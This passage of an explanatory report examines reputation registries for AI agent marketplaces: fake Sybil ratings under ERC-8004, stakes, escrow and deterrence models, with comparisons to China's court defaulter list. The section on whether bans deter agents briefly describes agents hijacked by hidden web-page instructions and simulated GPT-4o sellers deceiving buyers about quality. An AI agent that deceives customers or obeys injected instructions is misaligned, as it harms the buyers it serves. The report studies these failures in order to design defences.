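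Finally, changing a score should cost more than an attacker could gain. For the median agent, one more rating of 100 was enough to bring its average to 90, and the median transaction fee for a rating ranged from 0.27 cents on Base to 5.5 cents on Ethereum. The median agent with traceable income on Base had received $0.70, or 259 times the fee there. This ratio is only a rough guide to the incentive to cheat, because it uses an agent's past income rather than the gain from a better score. The incentive would be much clearer for a translator seeking a $35 job.

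### A mean, a median and ten fake raters

Suppose nine customers give a translator 90 out of 100, and a tenth report has a value of 10,000. The mean is (9 × 90 + 10,000) ÷ 10, or 1,081. The tenth rater may be honest, because 10,000 could be a revenue figure that someone's software failed to filter out.

The median, the middle value when the ratings are in order, is still 90. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting each value to the range for its tag and using a median or a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values. Either step would deal with the stray report in this example, since with a limit of 100 the mean would be 91.

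Neither works against someone with enough wallets. If a rival adds ten ratings of 0 to the nine honest ratings of 90, the median drops to 0. At the median fees in the study, this attack costs 2.7 cents on Base and 55 cents on Ethereum. A bad translator with nine honest ratings of 10 can also raise its median to 100 by adding ten ratings of 100.

The mean would be about 57 in that last case, so a median is not always safer. The median hardly moves while fake ratings are a minority, then jumps when they become a majority. Most agents have so few ratings that an attacker can easily buy a majority. In the study, the average rated agent had 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain.

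### How many raters are fake

A new wallet usually needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, and someone has to send it. Xiong and colleagues used this to look for Sybil identities. Starting with each reviewer's address, they repeatedly traced the first funder and grouped reviewers whose funding led back to the same source. They also joined groups across the three chains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
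|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as suspected Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The share of reviewers flagged as suspect can be misleading without the share of feedback they wrote. Ethereum had a larger proportion of suspects than BNB Smart Chain, but they wrote less than half of Ethereum's feedback, so most rated agents still had some feedback without the suspects' reviews. On BNB Smart Chain, the suspects were 59.2 per cent of reviewers, which was only 45 addresses, but they wrote nearly all the feedback.

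Common funding is good evidence that wallets are connected but weaker evidence of fraud. A company that sets up wallets for its customers would produce the same pattern, and so would an exchange that sends withdrawals to thousands of unrelated people from one address. The method leaves out wallets funded by smart contracts, which removes only some of these cases. It can also miss fakes, because a careful cheat could fund each wallet from a different source. Nobody knows the method's error rate because no list of confirmed fakes exists to test it against.

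Some groups behave in ways that are hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one then stopped transacting. The money had passed through a smart contract, so the main method probably missed these wallets.

Other groups were clearly automated but may not have been promoting anyone. One group of 20 reviewers on BNB Smart Chain wrote 21,863 reports on 312 agents, and 73 per cent of the scores were 70, which a seller buying praise would be unlikely to choose. Among agents on that chain that also had other feedback, removing the flagged reports raised the median agent's score by 9.1 points. On Ethereum, removing them lowered the median by 11 points, and by 15.9 for agents that had a valid description file and offered a service. The Ethereum pattern looks like sellers inflating their own scores. The reports on BNB Smart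 Chain may have had another purpose, such as qualifying for token rewards, but they make the registry just as useless to a buyer.

The concentration continued after May. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have since extended their study, *Web3 × AI Agents*, to 1 September 2026. They counted 505,567 feedback calls from 21,872 addresses, an average of 23 each. One address had written all the feedback on Gnosis, a smaller chain. They put Base at around 460,000 calls, about nine-tenths of the total and nearly four times the number in May. BNB Smart Chain had 29,626, only 182 more than in May if the two counts are comparable, so its feedback had almost stopped.

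The total also depends on which chains a study includes. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 527,270 records across 26 chains. Neither total is evidence that half a million customers were satisfied or dissatisfied.

### Giving each number a type

To make values comparable, Xiong and colleagues propose an official list of tags that fixes the unit, the permitted range and whether a higher number is better. The registry would reject a value outside the range, and software would average only values with the same tag. Some developers already do part of this. For example, Nuwa's modified version of the registry limits all feedback to between 0 and 100.

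This would stop a revenue figure from ending up in a quality score, but a false rating of 100 would still pass. Two honest customers could also still judge a translation by different standards. Someone would have to maintain the list and decide what deserves a tag. The proposal includes a standard tag for an overall rating, which could bring back the problem with the Chinese city scores.

### Tying feedback to payment

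Xiong and colleagues also recommend that every report refer to a settled payment or a verified task. If this is too demanding at first, the registry could at least show how many reports have such evidence and how many don't.

The present payment field doesn't help much. On Base, the funding method flagged 92.6 per cent of reports with a payment proof, the same share as for reports with no evidence. The study attributes this to the lack of checking, because a rater can put anything in the field. That can't be the whole explanation, because 668 of the 770 reports with a payment proof cited payments that did take place. The study traced those payments to a single address, a shared escrow account that holds customers' money until a job is complete. Either people were paying for fake business, or the method flagged some real customers, and the published figures don't show which.

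The study suggests checking that the money reached the rated agent's registered wallet before the feedback was submitted. The escrow account also complicates this check, because escrow payments go first to the shared account and later to an address that may not match the registered one. Applied strictly, the check would reject nearly all the traceable payment-backed feedback on Base. A developer in the online discussion of the standard by De Rossi and colleagues described a related problem. When a financial custodian signs a company's payments, the company's history builds up under the custodian's key and stays there if the company changes custodian.

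Even a reliable check would not prevent self-dealing. The translator's operator could send itself $35 from a second wallet, leave a glowing review and repeat this with the same $35, paying only the fees. If an escrow service kept 5 per cent, each fake review would cost $1.75, roughly 650 times the current price on Base. That would deter someone who wants thousands of reviews but not someone who needs five to win a large contract.

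*Anduin* (2026) tries to make self-dealing more expensive by ranking sellers according to how past payments flow through the market. This method needs no external credentials or hand-picked trusted raters. But a payment is still poor evidence of quality, as when the importer paid for its translation before anyone had read it.

### Deciding whose ratings count

A registry could give some raters more influence than others. At a minimum, it could limit how much one address contributes. The current registry has no such limit, and on Base a single reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Reviewers can easily avoid a per-address limit by using more addresses, so Xiong and colleagues suggest one combined limit for all addresses that share a source of funds or a verified identity. They would also extend the ban on rating one's own agent to all wallets in the owner's funding group.

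This method would be riskier as a rule than as a research tool. Honest customers of the same exchange could end up sharing a single vote, and cheats who knew the rule would fund their wallets separately. Verified identities would work better, but raters would have to give up some privacy.

Another approach is to trust raters who have good reputations themselves. The designers of ERC-8004 expected services that rate the reviewers to emerge, but by May none had. Such services would also have little data to work with. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that most feedback came from ordinary wallets and that agents rarely rated one another, so most raters have no record of their own.

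A buyer can avoid this by choosing a few raters it already trusts, such as a monitoring company that checks uptime. This is practical for simple technical measurements, but to judge translation quality, the buyer would need to know a reviewer who reads Polish. Whoever chooses the default list of trusted raters would also have considerable influence over which sellers get work.

### Separate records for separate kinds of work

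*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate "reputation card" for each type of task. Each card would also record how the work was checked, because some checks provide stronger evidence than others. The paper ranks static analysis, in which software inspects code without running it, as the weakest check, followed by automated tests and then review by experts who try to break the result.

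The paper gives the example of a security audit of software that controls $10 million. Agent α has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 per cent success rate, but only ten security tasks, which automated scanners checked. Agent β has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and expert reviewers judged 85 per cent of the audits successful. A single score would probably favour α. The proposed system would ignore the debugging records and choose β, or ask α for a larger deposit.

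This is the most direct way to avoid mixing unlike work, and β is a sensible choice. But separate cards leave less evidence on each one. β has an observed success rate of 85 per cent over 30 audits, so its long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 94 per cent. An ERC-8004 agent with four ratings would have almost no evidence on any card. Narrower categories make a record more relevant but less reliable, and *AgentReputation* does not establish how narrow they should be.

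The framework is a concept, not a running system. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard vocabulary for describing how someone checked a job, and no agreed way to measure how strong a check is. New agents would still start with empty cards, and an agent could collude with the people who verify its work. The researchers suggest choosing verifiers at random for important jobs, which would make collusion harder if the pool is large and its members are independent.

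### Independent validation

ERC-8004's third registry, the Validation Registry, is for checks by someone other than the customer. In the later draft on Ethereum's site, the agent's owner or operator names a validator and provides the input and output of a job. The validator returns a number from 0 to 100, where 0 can mean failure and 100 success. It can also link to its evidence and update its answer later.

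Most planned checks verify the computation. A validator could run the job again and risk losing a deposit if it reports falsely. A cryptographic proof could show that a particular model produced the output, or secure hardware could sign a statement of what software ran. In the standard's discussion, one developer described their own product, running on a test network, in which the worker deposits collateral and anyone can challenge the result for at least 24 hours. The two sides repeatedly narrow their disagreement until only one step of the computation remains, which takes 11 rounds for four billion steps. A check of that step then decides who loses the money.

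Such methods can establish that software sorted a list correctly, because a correctly sorted list is easy to define. They are much less useful for checking the translated safety manual. Running the translator again might produce the same bad Polish, and even a perfect proof of which model wrote it would not show whether it is readable. A person or model has to judge the translation, and either can be wrong or biased. Several AI validators built on the same model could make the same mistake, so five approvals might be little better evidence than one.

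The operator chooses the validator in this design, so it could pick a friendly one or request checks only for its best work. A buyer would have to look at who checked the work and what share of jobs they checked, as well as the result.

Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined 12 systems and standards for agent markets and found that none fully guaranteed that accepted work met the buyer's requirements. Seven offered a limited guarantee that depended on extra assumptions. The researchers also point out that a sound check is useless if the payment system ignores it. An escrow service can work as designed and still release the importer's $35 for work that falls short, because an authorised evaluator clicked "approve".

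There is little evidence of how validation works in practice. As of mid-May, Xiong and colleagues had found no confirmed deployment of the Validation Registry on the main blockchains they studied. In their September update, Shen and colleagues measured only the identity and reputation registries, the two they described as active.

### Court judgments and anonymous ratings

China's court list starts from much better evidence than ERC-8004 does. The tile supplier had to spend time and money to sue Chen, the decorator, who could dispute the claim before a judge. Under ERC-8004, someone could give her an anonymous rating of 0 for a fraction of a cent, without risking anything or explaining what she did wrong. She could post a reply, but no one would have to consider it.

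However, the judgment establishes only the debt, and the court can decide without a hearing that Chen is hiding money. People can also file sham lawsuits. Other Chinese records were based on much weaker sources, such as the handwritten tallies in Rongcheng's villages. The advantage therefore comes from the court procedure rather than from government record-keeping.

An agent marketplace can't require a court judgment for every complaint about a $35 translation, and ratings may be the only evidence available on jobs that small. A buyer can reasonably use ratings to decide where to risk a small sum, especially if the site shows which raters paid and what they bought, but they are a poor basis for a ban that other marketplaces will copy.

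For a ban, the closest equivalent to a judgment would be a decision in an escrow dispute. Both sides would submit the manual and the translation, and a Polish speaker with no connection to either side would decide the dispute and give written reasons. Even a short review could cost more than $35, so the marketplace would have to subsidise it, charge the loser or wait until several customers had complained about the same seller.

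## When the threat of exclusion changes behaviour

A ban based on good evidence may still fail to deter cheating. If the translation agent's operator gains more by cheating than it would lose from a ban, cheating remains more profitable than honest work, even when the marketplace catches it every time. A registry designer therefore has to compare the two amounts.

### The basic condition

Suppose an honest agent earns its operator *p* dollars a day. Later income is worth less to the operator, partly because the business may not last, so each day of waiting multiplies its value by a discount factor *d*, slightly below 1. If a ban costs the operator *T* days of income, it loses

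*p* + *pd* + *pd*² + … + *pd*ᵀ⁻¹ = *p*(1 − *d*ᵀ)/(1 − *d*).

Coming back under a new name may cost a further amount *k*, for example in registration fees or advertising. The threat of a ban deters cheating only if

one-off gain < *p*(1 − *d*ᵀ)/(1 − *d*) + *k*.

In an invented example, an agent earns $10 a day, the daily discount factor is 0.99 and a new identity costs nothing. Exclusion costs the operator about $260 if it needs 30 days to rebuild its business, $1,000 if the exclusion is permanent, and $10 if faked feedback restores buyers' trust within a day.

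Suppose a customer pays this agent $1,000 in advance for a job. An honest translator would keep the $1,000 too, so a cheating one gains only the cost of the work it skips. But an agent that holds customers' money, perhaps to buy goods for them, could gain nearly the whole sum by cheating. The table assumes this worst case and shows how large a stake the operator would have to risk before cheating became unprofitable.

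| Income lost | Value of the loss | Stake must exceed, if the registry catches every cheat | Stake must exceed, if it catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $10 | $990 | $1,990 |
| 30 days | $260 | $740 | $1,740 |
| All future income | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

The last column is higher because an operator with an even chance of escaping risks only half the loss on average.

The discount factor matters much more for permanent bans than for short ones. At 0.99 a day, a dollar due in a year is worth less than three cents today, a rate that fits an operator that doesn't expect to last. At 0.999, the loss from a 30-day ban rises only to about $296, but the loss from a permanent ban rises to $10,000. A lifetime ban therefore seriously threatens an operator with long-term plans but hardly deters one that intends to quit next week. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and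 colleagues, 2026) cites research on eBay which found that negative feedback about sellers rose by 44 per cent before they left.

The condition is harder to meet with agents. An agent can serve many customers at once, so the relevant gain is everything it can take before the first complaint appears. If thirty customers each pay $35 in advance, $1,050 is at risk. An operator may also lose hardly any income if it builds up several identities in parallel and sacrifices one at a time. Many agents have yet to earn enough for a ban to cost them much.

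### When a good name makes cheating pay

The basic condition treats the gain from cheating as fixed, so an agent with more business always has more reason to behave. In Gatta and colleagues' model, a good reputation also raises the gain from cheating, and they show when this increase outweighs the added reason to behave.

In each period of the model, the agent's score and the length of its record determine how much money it handles. An honest agent earns a fee on that money and decides how much to spend on quality, which affects its future score. A cheating agent takes a much larger share of the money once, then forfeits any stake, pays a re-entry cost and continues from a worse position. The agent chooses whichever course is worth more, counting all its later income.

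The paper's baseline fee is 6 per cent of the money handled, and a cheat can take 70 per cent. This example assumes that income is worth a tenth less for each period the agent has to wait and that starting again costs $50. It ignores spending on quality and any income after the restart. An agent that handles $100 a period can expect honest fees worth $60 in total. Cheating would bring in $70, or $20 after the cost of restarting, so it stays honest. An agent with a better reputation that handles $1,000 a period can expect honest fees worth $600, but cheating would leave it with $650, so it cheats.

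Gatta and colleagues derive a general rule for reputations that change slowly. Without a stake, temptation grows with reputation if

θ > *f*/(1 − β),

where θ is the share a cheat can take, *f* is the fee and β is the discount factor per period. In the example, 0.7 is greater than 0.06/0.1, or 0.6. If β rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the right-hand side becomes 1.2 and a better reputation makes the agent less tempted to cheat. Reputation is thus least reliable for agents that handle large sums for small fees, such as purchasing or trading agents, particularly if their operators are impatient. A translator that never holds more than its own price is a safer case.

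Requiring a stake can reverse the result. Suppose the $1,000 agent has to deposit 30 per cent of the money it handles, and locking up the deposit costs it 3 per cent of the deposit each period. Cheating then leaves the agent with $350 after it forfeits its $300 deposit. Honest work is worth $510, because the locked deposit costs $9 of the $60 fee each period. With these numbers, a stake of about 14 per cent is enough to stop the temptation to cheat from growing with reputation. An agent that ignored its future completely would need a stake of about 61 per cent to deter it.

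Stakes also have costs for honest agents. If the operator could earn a lot with the deposited money elsewhere, honest work becomes less attractive, and a larger stake can even increase the temptation to cheat for agents that handle large sums. In the slow-reputation case, raising the stake never turns an honest agent into a cheat, provided that locking up the money costs less than the agent earns in fees. Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens when it costs more. They also prove that a higher stake never raises the quality chosen by agents that always stay honest, and can lower it, because extra business brings in less profit. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

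The model also bears on what a registry should do with the record of an agent proven to have cheated. If the agent keeps its old identity with a lower score, it generally has more reason to cheat than if it had to start again, because it still benefits from its long history, and one bad rating among a thousand good ones is a weak punishment. But a forced restart is a stronger punishment only if a good reputation takes a long time to build, and the model leaves out faked feedback. If an agent can buy a perfect rating for a few cents, it may prefer starting again to keeping a damaged score.

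These results come from mathematics and simulations with assumed values. Nobody has yet fitted the model to data from an agent market, so the percentages show how the incentives interact and are not recommended settings.

### What honest newcomers pay

A registry can deter cheats by making it harder to start again under a new identity, but this also makes it harder for honest newcomers to join. Friedman and Resnick studied this problem on the early internet in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999), and Gatta and colleagues build on the 2001 journal version.

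In the model, players meet at random and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1, while two cheaters get nothing. Everyone can see what each name has done, and in every round some players leave and the same number of newcomers arrive.

If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round, and hardly anyone cheats. If players can get new names for free, a cheat can return looking like a newcomer. Cooperation can still survive if established players sometimes cheat newcomers and the newcomers put up with it, which Friedman and Resnick call paying dues. These dues make a new name worse than an old one with a good record, so nobody gains by cheating and starting again.

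When a tenth of the players change each round, these dues reduce the average payoff by about 5 per cent. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does significantly better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. When names are free, newcomers therefore face distrust even if everyone is reasonable, because distrust is about the least wasteful way to discourage cheats.

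In practice, dues can be milder. On early eBay, a seller might post goods immediately to an established buyer but wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear. A marketplace could similarly require new translation agents to deliver before they collect payment. If such conditions cost an operator $200, the largest gain from misconduct that a ban can deter in the 30-day example rises from $260 to $460, but every honest new translator also bears the $200 cost.

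An entry fee has the same effect and wastes less, because someone receives the money. But a fee high enough to deter a rich fraudster may also keep out a student who wants to offer translations. A stake is easier on honest operators because they get it back, but as Friedman and Resnick point out about bonds, someone needs the authority to decide who has misbehaved. A plain fee doesn't require that judgment.

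One proposal is to give each person a single identifier per market that cannot be replaced. An intermediary would check who the person was and sign the identifier without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. Other traders could then trust newcomers immediately, and not even the intermediary could connect the identifier to the person's name. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to the people who control the operators, not to each company they register.

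### Escrow and limits on losses

When an agent has too little future income for a ban to matter, a marketplace can reduce what the agent can steal, for example through escrow. Under ERC-8183, an Ethereum standard proposed in February 2026, the client deposits the money, the provider submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether to release the payment or refund it. If the importer had used this kind of escrow with an evaluator who read Polish, the translator would have gained nothing by sending nonsense, whatever its reputation.

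Escrow protects only the price of the job. A translator could deliver an excellent Polish translation, collect its $35 and sell the confidential manual to a competitor for $5,000. A stake could cover that harm, but only if it is large enough and stays locked until someone discovers the leak.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate) limits how much buyers can lose to a cheat's whole network of identities. Each agent trusts certain others up to a fixed sum. If the importer's agent trusts a printer's agent for $50 and the printer's agent trusts the translator for $20, the importer can pay the translator up to $20 along that route. The payment ties up $20 of trust at each step until the importer reports on the job. A good report frees the trust and lets the importer deal directly with the translator for the same amount in future, while a bad report uses up the trust permanently.

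Suppose honest agents trust a fraudster's identities for $20 altogether. The fraudster can create thousands more that vouch for one another, but honest agents' payments to all of them still can't total more than $20. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount buyers could lose grew in proportion to the number of identities under two simpler systems that added up feedback, but stayed at the limit under *AgentValve*.

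New sellers can pay a non-refundable fee for an equal amount of initial trust. A fraudster who pays $35 can at first put only $35 of buyers' money at risk, so a single theft brings no profit. Honest sellers also have to pay the fee and earn it back, so it is another form of dues.

The limit caps losses at any one moment, not the total over time. If the importer doesn't report by the deadline, the system treats the job as neutral and restores the trust. A translator whose customers can't read Polish could therefore cheat them repeatedly, and a customer who mistakenly praised the work would raise the limit.

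The system also refuses many honest payments while the network is small. In a test of 100 payments on a network of 1,055 agents, built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, at best half went through, and 44 could not have succeeded by any route. Nearly all payments succeeded on larger, denser simulated networks when the system could split them among several routes. Approving a payment between directly connected agents cost about $0.04 to $0.21, which is reasonable for a $35 translation but not for a one-cent purchase.

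### Whether a ban deters the agent or its operator

Software doesn't need income, so the threat of exclusion works through the operator. How the operator can respond depends on why the agent misbehaved. If the operator told it to send nonsense, a sufficiently costly ban gives the operator reason to stop. If the agent devised the misconduct itself while trying to maximise sales, the operator may not have known, but the threat of a ban gives it a reason to test the agent before release. If hidden instructions on a web page took over the agent, the operator can only improve the agent's defences. A ban would still protect other customers here, even if it deterred nobody.

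A language model might also respond to reputation directly if it can see its own rating or the records of others. Recent experiments testing this have had discouraging results for systems that rely on reputation alone.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models in four games where each player does better by being selfish, but everyone does better if all cooperate. They told each model to maximise its own points and recorded more than 50,000 decisions. In the reputation version, players met a new partner each round and could see what that partner had done in the previous three rounds. Each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. The results were rescaled from 0 per cent, where everyone behaved selfishly, to 100 per cent, where everyone cooperated.

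| Arrangement | Share of the gains from full cooperation |
|---|---|
| One game, no history | 7% |
| New partners, with the partner's recent record | 32% |
| New partners, with the records of the partner's past partners too | 23% |
| Same partner every round | 59% |
| A mediator that can play on the models' behalf | 70% |
| Contracts that pay or charge players for their choices | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that self-interested players could sustain full cooperation under the settings they used, so the incentives do not explain the low scores for reputation. The models did punish bad behaviour, cheating 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had cheated in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, which gave agents little reason to protect a good record.

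In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when the game was likely to end sooner, the opposite of what the basic condition predicts. The contracts did best, perhaps because they changed the payoff of the current choice and did not depend on how later partners would react.

The experiment is a limited guide to agent markets. Players could not refuse a partner, so it tested reputation but not exclusion. The difference between the two reputation versions is small compared with the uncertainty in the results. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newer models that have since overtaken them may handle reputation differently.

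Lei and colleagues simulated a market in which sellers running on GPT-4o chose both a product's real quality and the quality they advertised. Buyers learned the real quality only after paying. In one version, buyers could rate sellers up or down. In another, sellers could also back a claim with a deposit, and a buyer could pay to have the claim checked and receive the deposit if it was false. Sellers exploited the ratings-only market, while deposits reduced deception. Deposits also kept the market working better when the researchers sent sellers messages about financial pressure.

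GPT-4o dates from 2024 and was the weakest model in the games run by Tewolde and colleagues, so its behaviour is poor evidence about current agents. But Lei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with language-model sellers and human buyers, in which deposits also reduced cheating.

Other experiments try to isolate what the model understands. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), merchant agents see their star rating each round and know that it affects sales, but their instructions do not mention that false claims lower it, so they have to work this out from the penalty. *SODE* (2026) varies whether a model's choice affects its own public standing, which helps separate concern for its own reputation from a reaction to its partner's. The same treatment can produce very different responses even among small models. In *SODE*'s repeated games with one partner, a measure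 of how much a model reduced its cooperation ranged from 0.93 for Qwen3-8B to −0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Registry designers shouldn't assume that an agent will behave well because its rating is at risk. Threatening the agent's operator with a penalty is more dependable, provided the penalty would affect the operator.

### How Chinese debtors avoid the penalty

The Chinese court list shows how people respond to a penalty aimed at them personally. Some debtors pay or settle, which the top court says has happened 17.1 million times. The threat can work even before a debtor is listed. In its July 2025 text, reprinted in *Reflections on the Fundamental Role of Trust AND/AS Worthiness in Social Ordering*, the court describes giving debtors with good prospects but temporary difficulties one to three months before listing them. Some who had refused to pay then settled with their creditors. These debtors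 could still avoid the penalty by cooperating, but an agent permanently banned from a marketplace has nothing more to lose there.

The same text describes debtors who found it easier to avoid the penalty than to pay. Some owners closed a company and carried on the same business through a new one. Some legal representatives transferred that title to their mothers, who were nearly 90. A debtor named Di asked the court to lift his restrictions so that he could travel for cancer treatment, then made several trips to places including Hong Kong and Macau to spend money and gamble. The court passed its findings to the police, who detained him.

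Cao reports the case of Gu, a debtor in Jiangsu province whose bank account the court had frozen. Gu linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to his WeChat account and made more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan each, a total of more than 1 million yuan (about $144,000). While under the restrictions, he also bought plane and fast-train tickets and took 25 trips abroad. A court eventually convicted him of refusing to comply with its judgment.

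The court chose these cases as warnings, so they can't be used to estimate how common evasion is, but they illustrate which parts of the deterrence condition an operator can weaken. Starting a new company shortens the time without income, using a relative's name moves the penalty to someone else, and borrowing a bank card lets payments continue despite the ban. Agent operators can use all three methods more easily, since they can create a new wallet without a relative's help.

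A stake or an escrow payment is harder to evade in these ways because the marketplace already holds the money. The marketplace can refund the importer without finding out who controls the translator or where the rest of the translator's money has gone.

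## Setting the grounds for listing and counting the errors

A registry that can make exclusion a serious penalty also has to decide which conduct deserves it. The best-known ground for being put on the Chinese court list is that a debtor can pay but refuses. Courts have struggled to tell such debtors from people who have no money, and an agent registry would have similar trouble telling fraud from accidents.

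### Refusal and inability in Chinese courts

The Supreme People's Court distinguishes *shixin*, or breaking trust, from *shineng*, or losing ability. A *shixin* debtor has not obeyed a judgment and meets one of the six legal grounds for listing. A *shineng* debtor has completely lost the ability to pay, and a court has confirmed that there is no property to take. Many debtors fit neither definition. If Chen, the decorator who owes 300,000 yuan, has 20,000 yuan and a van she needs for work, she has not completely lost the ability to pay, but she cannot pay the full debt.

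The 2017 provisions do not explain how a court should find out whether a debtor can pay. A court can search for bank accounts and property, but if it finds nothing, the debtor may be poor or may have hidden the money.

Some courts have used the list itself to find out whether a debtor can pay. The *Xinyang Daily* (2026) describes a debtor in Henan province who owed 120,000 yuan (about $17,000). Online and conventional searches found nothing the court could seize, so it listed the debtor and publicised the case on social media. The debtor contacted the judge immediately and paid in full. The newspaper presents this as proof that the list deters, and the debtor evidently had access to money. But the published account mentions no evidence of that from before the listing. A debtor with no money would have looked the same to the court and would have stayed on the list.

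A debtor who was unable to pay could be taken off the blacklist later, once repeated searches had found no assets. Suzhou's trial rules on credit repair (2020) set the interval between searches at six months. The court therefore punished the debtor for refusing to pay before it recognised that they were unable to.

The top court has tried to correct this. In January 2020 it issued a guideline that allowed grace periods before listing and exempted full-time students whose debts came from illegal campus loans, according to Xinhua's *China to give grace period to people on credit blacklists* (2020). In July 2025 it published nine model cases on distinguishing people who refuse to pay from those who can't, and told courts to stop listing people mechanically.

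The clearest example of inability to pay among the nine cases is a debtor named Li, who owed compensation for a traffic accident. Li had been trying to pay before falling into hardship. The court treated this as inability and resolved the case through a settlement and state aid. Most of the other cases concern businesses in temporary difficulty. One court gave a heating company in Changchun a grace period, and another postponed penalties against a technology company so that it could keep operating.

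Daum had hoped to learn from the cases how to establish whether a debtor can pay. *Reflections on the Fundamental Role of Trust AND/AS Worthiness in Social Ordering* quotes his conclusion that they instead encourage a discretionary, ad hoc approach in which judges consider both the debtor's assets and attitude. He thinks the main concern is to avoid destroying viable businesses.

Courts have some reason to use discretion, because debtors could plan around a fixed test and courts that close more than ten million enforcement cases a year cannot investigate everyone's finances thoroughly. But Daum's criticism is serious, because attitude is poor evidence of ability to pay. A debtor with hidden savings can be polite and cooperative, while one with nothing may be angry and stop answering the phone. The cases are also little help in deciding about someone like Chen, whose business is too small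 for its closure to concern anyone else.

### Wrong person, wrong category, wrong judgment

Even a clear test produces wrongful listings if a court applies it to the wrong person. In July 2023 a shop in Shanghai declined the bank card of a security guard named Gu (not the Jiangsu debtor who used his in-laws' cards). He learned that a Beijing court had put him on the defaulter list over a loan of 957,000 yuan (about $137,000) that he had never taken out. 九派新闻's *身份证挂失多年竟成借款通行证，法院撤销原判，真正借款人获刑11年* (2026), which draws on an account by China's top prosecution office, explains that Gu had lost his identity card in 2010 and reported it, and that a man named Gao later used the cancelled card to open a bank account in Gu's name and received the loan through it.

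The lender sued Gu. Nobody signed for the summons at his registered address, so the court gave notice by public announcement and ruled against him in his absence. An earlier summons had reached his father, but according to a second press account, both men thought it was a scam.

Gu twice asked a higher court for a retrial, but it refused both times for lack of evidence. When prosecutors took up the case in 2024, they found that the identity number on the loan note was wrong and that the bank's security footage showed a different man. Police matched the fingerprints and images to Gao, and the lender recognised him from photographs. The court cancelled the judgment in February 2026, more than two and a half years after the shop declined Gu's card. Gao received an eleven-year prison sentence.

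A student named Fu got into similar trouble by selling access to a real identity. According to 新京报's *大学生兼职“刷脸认证”被登记为法定代表人，遭限高后起诉维权* (2026), an intermediary on social media paid Fu 700 yuan (about $100) to provide identity documents and complete a face scan. Fu then became the registered legal representative of a company they had never dealt with, and came under spending restrictions when it could not pay its debts. When Fu sued, the company argued that Fu had completed the registration steps voluntarily, but the court found no real connection between the two and ordered the company to remove Fu from its registration. The face scan correctly identified Fu but could not show who ran the company.

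In November 2020, a court in Zhengzhou restricted a nine-year-old girl's spending because she had not repaid 550,000 yuan that a buyer had given her father for the family's flat. The court had identified her correctly, but a child was the wrong kind of person to restrict. The authorities had executed her father for murdering her mother and grandmother. His parents had given up their inheritance, which left the girl responsible for the debt, according to Apple Daily's *Chinese court says sorry for banning 9-year-old debt defaulter from consumption* (2020). The courts had also ordered the buyer to return the flat to the family, but as a child she could hardly sell it to repay him.

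The court restricted the girl's spending. It did not blacklist her, though press reports often say it did, and courts cannot list minors. The court lifted the order within three weeks, after a Chinese newspaper publicised the case. Sixth Tone's *Henan Court Revokes Spending Sanctions on Deceased Debtor's 9-Year-Old Child* (2020) reports that the court called the order "wrong" and blamed staff for "making judgements like machines". Her date of birth alone should have stopped the order, and a Beijing lawyer quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Nine-year-old found liable by court for dead father's debts* also thought the judges had not properly examined her ability to pay.

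Cases where a court or agency identified the right party but misjudged its conduct are harder to prove, because an outsider rarely has the evidence needed to decide the matter again. The closest example comes from an agency's records, not the court list. Von Blomberg and Yu (2023) report that a court in Deyang ordered an agency to delete a negative record because the agency had not told the party about the planned decision or heard its defence. The agency had therefore reached its conclusion without hearing the evidence most likely to contradict it, though the ruling doesn't establish that the party had behaved well.

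### Missing checks and missing figures

In *Rules for Ensuring the Accuracy of Social Credit Data*, Klöber (2023), a researcher in Chinese law at the University of Cologne, looked for checks that might catch errors before they do harm. Klöber examined national laws, provincial regulations and the rules that government departments wrote for their own blacklists. The study covers factual errors (data that is incorrect, incomplete or out of date) but not legal errors such as excessive punishment, so it is more relevant to Gu's case than to the Deyang one.

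Few of the rules required an agency to notify people before or after it decided to list them. A quarter of the departmental documents and most of the provincial ones had no notification procedure, and some treated publication of the blacklist as the notice. Only documents that required advance notice provided for a review before listing, and none of those suspended the listing during the review. Only a third of the departmental documents made the agencies supplying data responsible for its quality.

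Klöber considers the biggest weakness to be the lack of solid checks before listing, since most relief comes only after an entry is published, when others may already have copied it. The rules varied widely, and some of the richer eastern provinces had promising ones. These findings describe what the documents required, and officials may have done better or worse in practice.

Nobody appears to have published an overall error rate for the court list. The top court counts new entries, exits and debtors who paid, but not people who should never have been listed. 刘 (2025) reported that exits through credit repair exceeded new entries for the first time in 2024. Those exits include both debtors who paid and people who left the list for other reasons, so they don't show how many entries were mistakes. If only 1% of new entries were wrong, courts would have made nearly 25,000 wrongful entries that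 year.

### Evidence for listing an agent

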